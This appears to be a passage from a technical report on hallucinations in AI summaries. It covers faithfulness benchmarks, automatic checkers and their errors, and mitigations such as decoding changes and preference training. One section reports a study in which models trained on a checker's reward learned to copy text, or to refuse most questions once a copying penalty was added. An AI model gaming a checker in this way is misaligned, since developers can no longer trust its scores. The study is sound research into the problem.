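Yuan and Zhang (2025) tested this more systematically in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*. They took 100 documents from each of eight datasets, including news, chats, scientific papers, tables and chapters of novels. GPT-4.1 summarised them with a plain instruction and with eight prompts that added steps, such as thinking step by step, planning the summary, extracting important sentences first, revising a draft, or writing several drafts and choosing the best. Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, received only the plain instruction.

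The extra steps did not reliably help. Without examples in the prompt, revising a draft or choosing among several drafts produced the summaries closest to the human-written references. When the prompt included two examples, the plain instruction did better on that measure. The plain instruction also scored above most of the elaborate prompts on automatic measures of faithfulness. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness score.

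Across all twelve systems, closer resemblance to the references was associated with lower faithfulness (a correlation of −0.685). This may be partly because some references, such as those in XSum, contain unsupported details, so a summary that adds such details can resemble them more closely. The reasoning models also tended to copy more of the source's wording, which makes errors less likely and is easy for an automatic measure to classify as faithful.

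Adding a step to the prompt can introduce an error. An article about cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommended a length of 2–3 inches for cooking but allowed longer pieces for eating raw. When the prompt had GPT-4.1 divide the article into sections and combine summaries of them, the result recommended 2–3 inches for all the sticks. With the plain instruction, the model kept the distinction. Dividing the article added an extra round of shortening, and the model dropped the condition about cooking in the process.

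Human raters agreed that GPT-5 was comparatively faithful, giving it 4.42 for faithfulness, compared with 3.98 for GPT-4.1 when GPT-4.1 extracted sentences first. They also gave GPT-5 the lowest conciseness score of the five systems they rated. Its good result is compatible with its hallucination rate above 10% on the Vectara leaderboard, because Yuan and Zhang compared it only with other OpenAI models and did not fail a whole summary for one bad claim.

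GPT-5 became less faithful to its sources when it reasoned more. The researchers varied its reasoning depth from minimal to high on instructional articles, scientific papers and tables. Both automatic measures of faithfulness fell as the depth increased, while resemblance to the references hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons more fills gaps in the source instead of compressing it. That would fit circumstantial inference well, since reasoning encourages steps like working out who Johnny's parents are. But the human raters did not assess this experiment, and nobody sorted the errors by type.

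A second test, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a less regular result. The table shows scores on AlignScore, one of the two faithfulness measures, where 1 is best. The columns show how many tokens the model could use for reasoning.

| Source | 0 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Scientific papers | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Tables | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

AlignScore was highest with a little reasoning for both news and scientific papers, and fell with more. But for scientific papers, the other measure was highest at 1,024 tokens, where AlignScore was lowest. The test doesn't establish how much reasoning is best, because it used 100 documents per dataset and the two measures gave conflicting results. However, the results make it unlikely that more reasoning consistently makes summaries either more or less faithful.

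Experiments on other tasks also gave mixed results. A larger model was hardly better at ignoring the sentence about Honda, but the strongest of the three OpenAI models failed least often on questions about meetings.

Current models invent far less when they summarise a short, simple article than 2020 models did when they summarised BBC stories. Among recent models, though, those with higher scores for general ability don't reliably stay closer to their sources.

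### Guessing without a source

Some widely quoted "hallucination rates" don't measure how often models add unsupported claims to summaries. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without supplying any text. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed instead of declining. In November 2026 the firm reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its results from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

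A rate of 59% covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 40, it would give about 24 wrong answers. The rate does not measure how often the model's summaries contain unsupported claims, because a model that guesses at a forgotten date can still copy the date correctly from an article.

The distinction also matters for AI Overviews. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in Artificial Analysis's tests was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3's. But those tests measured answers from memory, so we can't infer from them how often an overview based on the newer model would make claims that its linked sources don't support.

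Models also hallucinate often in conversations without a supplied text. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the average hallucination rate in one such test fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Larger Claude models also did better than smaller ones. Reasoning helped, but models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. The advantage of stronger models was much more consistent on this test than on the summarisation leaderboards. This may be because larger models have learned more facts and have to guess less often, which matters little when the facts are already in the article.

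The two abilities should both matter when a search returns pages that don't answer the question. A model that rarely guesses might report that the pages contain no answer, while one that tends to guess might answer from memory or from a page about another company. Researchers could test this by giving the models on the AA-Omniscience list the same sets of irrelevant pages and counting how often each one answers anyway.

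## How unsupported claims are detected

Leaderboards and audits usually use software to find unsupported claims, because people read too slowly to check thousands of summaries. The software makes mistakes, and so do the people whose judgments developers use to train and test it. A published error rate therefore depends on the checker as well as the model that wrote the summaries.

### Checking one claim at a time

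A typical checker works in four steps:

1. It splits the summary into atomic claims and replaces words like "it" with names.
2. It searches the source for the passage most relevant to each claim.
3. It decides whether the passage entails the claim. In practice, this means asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the passage.
4. It combines the verdicts into a result for the whole summary.

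Suppose someone asks about a shop called Alder Magazines. The search engine finds a customer's review of the shop and a law firm's article about a different company, Alder Media (both companies are invented for this example). The model writes: "Be careful with Alder Magazines. It phones small businesses and then sends them invoices for directory entries. One customer also waited three extra weeks for a magazine."

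The opening advice makes no factual statement, so a checker may skip it. The rest contains three claims.

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict if the checker confuses the companies | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Magazines phones small businesses | "The company phones small businesses" (law firm's article) | Supported | Unsupported |
| Alder Magazines then sends them invoices for directory entries | "A few days later, they receive an invoice for a directory entry" (law firm's article) | Supported | Unsupported |
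| A customer of Alder Magazines waited three extra weeks for a magazine | "My March issue came three weeks late" (review) | Supported | Supported |

The law firm's article names Alder Media only in its headline, so the passage that the checker retrieves refers to "the company". The passage describes the same calls and invoices as the claims and does not contradict them. A checker that compares only the claim and the passage cannot detect that they concern different companies. Even if the passage included the name, a checker might miss the difference because "Alder Media" is so similar to "Alder Magazines".

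To combine its verdicts, a checker can score each claim 1 if it judges that the source supports the claim and 0 if not. A strict checker takes the lowest score, so one unsupported claim fails the whole summary. A more lenient one takes the average. With the correct verdicts, the summary scores 0 under the strict rule and 1/3 under the lenient one. If the checker confuses the companies, the summary scores 1 under both.

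The average also depends on how the first step splits the summary into claims. A checker that treated the calls and the invoices as a single claim would give the summary 1/2 instead of 1/3. This is one reason Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn against comparing scores from checkers that split text differently.

### Evidence about the wrong subject

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that model-written biographies can mix facts about different people with the same name and still score well when each claim is checked separately. A Llama model wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of an American football figure. Each claim was supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography scored 100% on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of claims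 that a collection of texts supports.

Their remedy is to group the claims before checking them. If $S$ is the whole collection and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the claims, the usual score and the corrected one are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[S \vDash c_i] \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\sum_{c \in g} \mathbb{1}[S_g \vDash c]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each group $g$ contains the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, and $S_g$ contains only the text about the real person who best matches the group. Human annotators applied both rules to 100 biographies by each of three models. The correction lowered the usual score from 98.3% to 92.1% for ChatGPT, from 91.9% to 83.2% for Tulu and from 94.8% to 78.4% for Llama, which moved Llama from above Tulu to below it.

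If a checker used only pages about Alder Magazines, the claims about telephone calls and invoices would fail the check. But the checker would first have to know which company each page is about. Wikipedia gives each person a separate page, but on the open web the checker would have to work this out itself, which the summariser failed to do. Restricting the checker to pages about one subject would also miss false connections between true claims about that subject.

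A checker can also be too strict about whether a source and a claim describe the same event. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model rejected a claim because the passages did not mention specific names, although human annotators thought they clearly described the same event. Overall, the model answered "not enough information" for 59 of 105 supported claims. Smaller models were too lenient. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, they accepted a passage about a prank website as counter-evidence, although the passage had been written for a different claim.

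### How detectors did on hard cases

FaithBench, a collection by Bao and colleagues, showed how unreliable detectors were in 2024. It contains 660 summaries, which ten models produced by each summarising the same 66 passages. Annotators graded doubtful text as *benign* if readers would accept it, *questionable* if people might classify it differently, and *unwanted* if it was a clear error.

The researchers counted questionable and unwanted text as errors and measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 57.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.9%. These scores are low partly because the researchers chose passages on which several of these detectors often disagreed, so they may not reflect how well detectors do on ordinary summaries.

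The ranking of the summarising models also depended on which grades were counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted text in 49.2% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When questionable and benign text were also counted, its rate rose to 83.6% and it fell to joint seventh. A reader who accepts harmless inferences would therefore rank the models differently from one who does not.

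*FaithJudge*, the method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, also gives the judging model nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations. On the same collection, with the benign and questionable cases removed, it reached 84.0% using OpenAI's o3-mini-high, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary detector. This works for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but nobody can annotate nine summaries in advance for every new search. Benign additions also remained difficult. In a version of the test that offered "benign" as an answer, the method labelled only 10 of 84 benign summaries as benign and 51 as fully consistent.

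### Three kinds of checker

Ding and colleagues tested the three main kinds of checker on the same summaries, using many of FaithBench's passages with new labels. The table shows one checker of each kind. It leaves out ambiguous sentences and sentences that need outside knowledge, such as the one about the green jacket.

| | Trained entailment model | General language model as judge | Detector of internal activity |
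|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Source and claim | Source, claim and instructions | Source, summary and a model's internal vectors |
| What comes out | Probability that the source supports the claim | A label, often with a reason | A risk score |
| Example | MiniCheck 7B | GPT-5 | ReDeEP |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.8% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Unsupported sentences found | 25.7% | 71.0% | 66.7% |
| Warnings that were correct | 55.4% | 69.8% | 20.1% |

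GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it was one of five models that flagged likely labelling errors while the researchers were building the test. But human annotators made the final decisions, and the gap in scores is large. DeepSeek-V3, another general model, scored only 60.4%, about the same as MiniCheck.

#### Trained entailment models

Entailment models learn from pairs of texts labelled to show whether one supports the other. They need little computing power, and some are very good at detecting unsupported claims when the output's wording stays close to the source's. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a small entailment model that organised claims and evidence into a graph found 92.7% of the errors in answers based on supplied text. A language model used as a judge found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their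 sources, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was only 52.2%.

More recent checkers are larger and can explain their verdicts. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with 8 billion parameters that judges whether a source supports a claim and gives a reason. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write explanations for claims with known labels, then discarded explanations that led to the wrong label or did not make the right one easier to predict. They then trained FaithLens further, rewarding it for a correct verdict and for an explanation that enabled an untrained small model to reach the same verdict.

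In a test on about 1,200 examples from twelve datasets, the detector FaithLens had a macro-F1 score of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2, 82.1 for o3 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 averages a detector's performance on supported and unsupported claims, and a perfect score is 100. A lead of 0.3 points on so few examples does not show that FaithLens is better than GPT-5.2. FaithLens was much cheaper, though, at about 10 cents for the whole test compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

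The twelve datasets were probably easier than Ding and colleagues' summaries, on which MiniCheck did only slightly better than chance. The two studies used different measures, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a high average on the twelve datasets does not guarantee good results on difficult summaries. Splitting the datasets' claims further changed the average score of each of the ten checkers tested by at most half a point. Many of those claims were already short, so splitting could still help with whole summaries.

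#### Language models as judges

A language model judging whether a claim is supported needs to see the source. Kumar and colleagues gave three models claims from LLM-AggreFact, a standard collection for testing checkers. Their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The models' scores were similar even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. This supports searching for the relevant passage before checking a claim, provided that the search finds the right one.

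Judges can miss a change in who is making a claim. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested this on notes that an AI system writes for its own later use, some of which turn hearsay into fact. A judge missed 14 of the 20 notes that a person had flagged as misleading. Its explanations included the comment that a note "accurately captures the core fact". A judge making the same mistake would accept a summary that presents a customer's complaint as the shop's established practice. The study used only one set of instructions and two models, and other instructions might work better.

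Judges also have background knowledge that can fill gaps in the source. Ding and colleagues found that their judges mostly classified sentences needing outside knowledge as faithful. For example, a judge may accept a summary's explanation of what a green jacket means in golf even though the article never explains it. Plausible additions are a particular problem because whatever led the model to write them may also lead the judge to accept them.

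#### Detectors of internal activity

ReDeEP compares how much a model draws on the source and on its stored knowledge. A newer detector is RAGLens, which Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at any token. If $z_{t,k}$ is the activity of feature $k$ at token $t$, the detector records its highest value in the response:

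$$\bar{z}_k = \max_{t}\, z_{t,k}$$

One detection method selects the internal features that best distinguish faithful from unfaithful responses in labelled examples, then adds up their contributions to get a risk score. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B was active on unsupported numbers and dates, which are typical of plausible additions. For example, it was active on "at the age of 34" when the source did not mention an age.

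This detector had a balanced accuracy of 75.8% on Llama-2-7B's responses in the RAGTruth collection, compared with 68.2% for ReDeEP. It worked less well on unfamiliar material. A version trained only on summaries had an AUC of 0.82 on other summaries but 0.64 on texts written from structured data. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random bad response a higher risk score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance. Similarly, a version of Onyshchuk and colleagues' attention-based detector trained on one set of news summaries scored 44.2% on another set, which is worse than guessing.

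Simpler signals are also weak on summaries. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a detector based on the probabilities Qwen3-8B assigned to the words of a response had an AUC of 0.69 on RAGTruth but only 0.55 on XSum. This may be partly because plausible additions are likely to consist of probable words.

Companies that sell access to their models usually do not reveal the models' internal vectors. Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, avoid this problem by having a small open model read GPT-4.1-mini's output and measuring the small model's activity. They report that the method generalises to GPT-4.1-mini's responses. However, it shows only how the small model processes the text, not what happened inside GPT-4.1-mini when it wrote the text.

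### When people disagree about the labels

Developers judge all these checkers against human labels, but people often disagree on the labels. In FaithBench's first round, annotators worked independently, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 collections. They used language models to select 344 suspicious cases, and pairs of annotators examined each one, initially agreeing on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, the researchers classified 6.7% of all the examples as mislabelled and 9.1% as ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among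 nine checkers.

Another problem arises when annotators give one label to a whole summary. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people often seem to accept a summary if most of it is correct. In summaries that people had labelled faithful, the researchers looked for sentences that five language models all considered unsupported. An annotator reviewed 78 of these sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

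In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked whether better labels would make automatic checkers look more accurate. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries from two older datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Two reviewers re-examined cases where the models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. They could see the original label, each model's reason and the words it marked as unsupported. The reviewers agreed with each other in 87.8% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of those from SummEval.

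| | QAGS-C, original labels | QAGS-C, revised labels | SummEval, original labels | SummEval, revised labels (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini's accuracy | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Summaries with hallucinations | 51.9% | 56.2% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The results suggest that some of the models' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels, including unsupported claims that the original annotators had missed. But the design favoured the models. The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and a persuasive reason from a model could have influenced them. When they disagreed, a vote among five labels, two of them from the models, decided the case. The team also never re-examined summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes shared by the models and the label remained in the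 data. For the other 142 disputed summaries in SummEval, the team assumed that reviewers would have reached similar decisions.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, although Zhang and colleagues' review also found unsupported claims that annotators had missed. A stronger test would give a random sample of summaries to independent reviewers who could not see the models' answers.

### What this means for published error rates

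These studies do not give a single correction for every published rate. Atasoy and colleagues' revisions increased the number of summaries with hallucinations, but Seo and colleagues' revisions often reduced the number of unsupported claims. In their sample of news summaries from one collection, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and those labelled supported rose from 47 to 62.

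Mistakes by the checker can have a larger effect, especially when a model rarely makes unsupported claims. Let $r$ be the true share of unsupported sentences, $a$ the share of these that the checker catches, and $b$ the share of supported sentences that it correctly passes. The share that it flags is

$$f = ra + (1-r)(1-b)$$

In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT-5 flagged 71% of unsupported sentences ($a = 0.71$) and, based on its balanced accuracy, correctly passed about 94% of supported ones ($b \approx 0.94$). If 15% of a model's sentences were unsupported, GPT-5 would flag about 16%, close to the true rate because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel. If only 2% were unsupported, it would flag about 7%, and roughly four in five of those flags would be false. Halving the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 7.3% to 6.7%. GPT-5 would probably raise fewer false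 alarms on ordinary articles than on the difficult passages in this test, but small differences between the best models on a leaderboard could still be largely due to the checker's errors.

A checker can still reduce how much text people have to read. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to relevant web pages and had it sort sentences into those that the source explicitly supported and those that needed some inference. Over 60% of the sentences were in the explicitly supported group, and fewer than 4% of that group were unfaithful. People could then concentrate on the rest, which would include most of the plausible additions. The method would be less reliable for a summary like the one about Alder Magazines, because a checker that confused the two companies could classify the false claims as explicitly supported.

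## How unsupported claims can be reduced, and at what cost

Checkers find some unsupported claims after a model has written them. Developers can also try to prevent them by changing the model's instructions, the way it selects words, its training, or the search system around it. Each remedy helps with some causes and does little about others.

### Instructions

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model in the prompt to use only the source. This is not enough on its own, because leading models given such an instruction still added unsupported claims on Vectara's test.

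He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, tested a stricter version, in which models had to write a text from a list of short statements without adding anything. In tasks where a model could choose which statements to use, including news summaries, no model managed this in more than 70% of its texts. The paper also reports that leading models hallucinated in over 70% of texts, but that figure comes from tasks where the model had to use every statement, and it counts omissions as failures. The automatic checker required each claim to match a supplied statement in meaning, so a valid inference could count as an addition.

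Telling models to be faithful can make some of them less so. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in one central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. When models summarised the version they rejected, they often softened, corrected or even reversed the claim. An instruction to report the document faithfully improved the models' scores by a median of 8.8 percentage points, but five of the fifteen models got worse.

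Gemma-3 12B shows how this can happen. Without the instruction, it often reported a false claim accurately, then added a separate note that the claim was wrong. The researchers accepted this as faithful. The instruction prohibited adding any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", which ruled out such notes. On one group of sensitive documents, the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points. The experiment measured changes to claims in the source, so the 8.8 points don't indicate how much the instruction would reduce additions.

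One reason for the limited effect may be that instructions influence the next word much less than the source does. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, replaced the instruction and the passage one at a time and found that the passage affected the model's predictions many times more. The instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted something the model had memorised, which is not the case when a source only omits a detail.

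Specific instructions may work better than general ones. Peters and Chin-Yee asked models to avoid inaccuracies, and this backfired, whereas telling models to preserve uncertainty in clinical notes reduced the number of lost qualifiers. The two results come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Another approach is to repeat part of the source in the prompt. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried this with six models and eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. Repeating one or two sentences, even randomly chosen ones, made the summaries share more words with the abstract. This is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because a model can increase this overlap just by copying the repeated sentences.

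Developers can also ask a model to quote its evidence before making a claim, but the model can misquote. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that quotations written in the ordinary way can create an "illusion of evidence grounding". In its method, the model produces a special token to begin a quotation, and the software then allows only exact passages from the source. Nearly all the resulting quotations were word for word, and the answers were no less accurate.

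An exact quotation can still be about the wrong subject. In the invented example of Alder Magazines, the sentence "A few days later, they receive an invoice for a directory entry" appears in the law firm's article, but that article is about Alder Media. Quoting it would make the accusation against Alder Magazines look better supported.

Finally, a prompt can tell the model what to write when the source doesn't address the question. This instruction is easy to add, but developers can't rely on it, because models told to reply "No insights found" often wrote a summary anyway.

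### Context-aware decoding

*Context-aware decoding* changes how the system selects each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice at every step, once with the source and once without it. Each run gives every possible next word a *logit*, a raw score that software later converts into a probability. The method combines the two logits:

$$\text{score} = (1 + a) \times \text{logit with source} - a \times \text{logit without source}$$

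The number $a$ sets the strength of the correction, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary decoding. The formula favours words that the source makes more likely over words that would have been likely without it. It uses the same comparison as van der Poel and colleagues' correction for stock phrases.

The table applies the formula with $a = 0.5$, the value Shi and colleagues used for summaries. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities assume that only two words are possible. In the first case, the source is the review of Alder Magazines ("My March issue came three weeks late"), and the summary so far is "Customers complain about subscription". In the second, the source combines the shop's terms, which mention invoices for magazines, with the law firm's article about Alder Media, and the summary so far is "Alder Magazines sends invoices for".

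| Source | Next word | Logit with source | Logit without source | Score | Ordinary probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | traps | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 60% | 38% |
| Review | delays | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 40% | 62% |
| Terms and article | magazines | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 55% | 17% |
| Terms and article | directory | 2.8 | −1.0 | 4.7 | 45% | 83% |

The correction works in the first case. "Traps" is a familiar word after "subscription", but the review makes it slightly less likely, so "delays" now ranks above it.

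In the second case, the correction causes the error. "Magazines" is a predictable word for what a magazine shop invoices for, so the source hardly changes its logit. "Directory" is unexpected, and the law firm's article raises its logit by 3.8. The formula favours "directory" because of this increase, even though the article is about another company.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on eight models, and an automatic measure of factual consistency improved for all of them on two sets of news articles. For LLaMA-30B, it rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set and from 47.7 to 66.4 on the other, XSum. With ordinary decoding, the summary of an XSum obituary for an Irish actor named Lally described him as a "Westminister actor" who had died "aged 82", and neither detail came from the article. With context-aware decoding, the summary instead mentioned two television series that the article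 named. Obituaries typically give an age, so this is the kind of addition the method should remove.

These models are old, and newer ones benefit less. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) had three models summarise dialogues and scored the summaries with AlignScore. Context-aware decoding raised the score from 74.8 to 77.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.8 to 81.0 for the 70B version, but lowered it from 68.9 to 64.6 for Ministral-3-8B.

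Tao and Agrawal also gave the models questions with misleading passages. One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China, and the passage mentioned an announcement in 1978 but not the correct date, 1 January 1979. On such questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 36.2% with ordinary decoding to 11.4% with context-aware decoding. Under a more lenient judge, which accepted differently worded answers, it fell from 51.3% to 32.5%.

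Their remedy is to ignore the passage when it hardly changes the model's prediction and the model is already confident. This helps with questions whose answers the model knows, but it suits summaries less well, because a summary that took "1 January 1979" from the model's stored knowledge would be correct but unsupported by the source.

A system given several documents can compare them. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026), the model first judges whether each document contains enough information to answer the question. The system then favours words that the most promising document makes more likely than the least promising one does. The researchers tested this on invented company facts, with one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. With five documents, Qwen3.5-9B was right 17.8% of the time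 with both ordinary and context-aware decoding, and 21.5% with the new method. Without the initial judgement of each document, a smaller model lost 6.3 of its 16.7 points, so choosing the right document accounted for much of its performance.

That question might not catch the error about Alder Magazines, because a model that confuses the two companies could rate the law firm's article as a very good answer.

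Context-aware decoding needs two predictions for every word, which roughly doubles the computation. Li and colleagues' full method also needs a separate prediction for each document. Both methods require access to the model's logits, which companies often don't provide to customers. A search company that runs its own model already has that access.

### Training models to stay with the source

Training takes more work at the start but needn't slow the model down afterwards. One common method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

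In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) paired good summaries with damaged versions. To make the damaged versions, they replaced names and other details with false ones, then paraphrased at least one sentence and added unsupported information. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals, and used GPT-4o to estimate what share of the statements in new summaries was faithful to the source.

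| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fine-tuned on good summaries | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Pairing good summaries with rejected ones helped the two smallest models, but it gave the larger models no improvement beyond what they had gained from good summaries alone. The larger models already scored close to 1, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The smallest model improved less, or not at all, when the rejected summaries contained too much unsupported material.

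He and colleagues designed pairs that depend more directly on the source. They started with a list of statements and a text based on it, then removed some statements and had a model write a second text from the shorter list. Each text was the better answer for the list it was based on. A model can't learn this difference by judging which text is true or well written, because which text is better depends on the list.

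After this training, the share of supported claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's texts rose from 73.6% to 93.3% on tasks where it could choose which statements to use. On tasks where it had to use all of them, a score that also penalises omissions rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, so the model had not improved just by writing less. However, the sources were lists of clear, relevant statements without contradictions, which are much tidier than web pages.

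The choice of preferred answers in training can also make models less faithful. Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap between a model's faithfulness to documents it agreed with and to documents it disagreed with. For Tulu 3 8B, this gap grew from 6.3 to 26.1 percentage points during preference training. In their own version of the training, they changed the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of documents the model disagreed with counted as better. Repeating only the preference training with these pairs reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

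### Satisfying the checker by copying

Developers can also reward a model directly for the share of its sentences that a checker considers supported. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that this encourages copying. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that are supported, $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is

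$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one set of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves. If the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, then at these rates a model that copies 40% of its sentences gets about 0.92, and one that copies 70% gets 0.95. Copying more raises the reward without making the model's own sentences more reliable.

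The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with this reward to answer questions from supplied passages. They then tried two common defences: a penalty for drifting far from the original model and a penalty for copying.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Average length | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
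| Reward and penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would choose the second row, where the model copied a few words and wrote little else. The penalty for copying stopped this, but the model then refused most questions or wrote empty sentences, such as "The song was released" when asked about a song.

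Pham and colleagues instead train models with a method that rewards a sentence only if the passages support it, the model wrote it in its own words, and it adds something relevant to the question. Across four models and five collections of questions, this training reduced the error rate of sentences in the models' own words by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. People who checked one model's answers to 250 questions found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

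This reward has a drawback for searches like the one in Munich. The model gets no reward for declining, so it declined less often, even when the passages didn't contain an answer. In those cases, the judging model rated the original model's refusal higher. The checker's mistakes also carry over into the reward. A checker that confused Alder Media with Alder Magazines would reward the false accusation, as long as the model paraphrased it.

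### Checks built into the system

A search system can check the pages it finds before the model writes anything. When someone searches for a company, software could compare the company name, address and website on each page with those of the company searched for. It could then discard pages about other companies or label them clearly. This would target the main error in the Munich overviews. When Google gave its assurance that most overviews are accurate, it didn't say whether it checks which company a page is about. A strict check would also discard useful pages that mention only a brand or a former name.

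After the model has written a text, the system can require a link for every claim and check whether the linked page supports it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested such checks on legal citations. With an ordinary prompt, models tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. A revised prompt instructed them to check whether the specific page supported the claim and whether any quoted words appeared there. It also included an example of a related but wrong page from the same case. On hard examples from legal briefs, the revised prompt raised recall by 6.5 to 35.5 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5 improved even on citations without quotations, so it wasn't just matching words. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, which would also rise if the new prompt simply made models reject more citations.

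A system can check claims and revise or delete those that fail. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) checks facts extracted from a meeting one by one, flagging assumptions and exaggerations. *AgenticSum* (2026) instead checks finished clinical summaries and marks unsupported passages for revision. Checking extracted facts stops an early mistake from spreading, but it can't catch an addition the model makes later, while turning the facts into prose.

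Deleting every claim that a checker flags also removes some supported claims. Suppose a checker catches 71% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 6% of supported ones, similar to GPT-5's results on Ding and colleagues' difficult sentences. If 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, deletion will remove about seven of them and five supported claims, reducing the unsupported share from 10% to about 3%. If only two of the 100 are unsupported, it will remove one or two of them and about six supported claims. Automatic deletion therefore makes more sense for a model that often adds unsupported claims than for one that rarely does. The benefit would be smaller for common-sense additions, which checkers are especially likely to miss.

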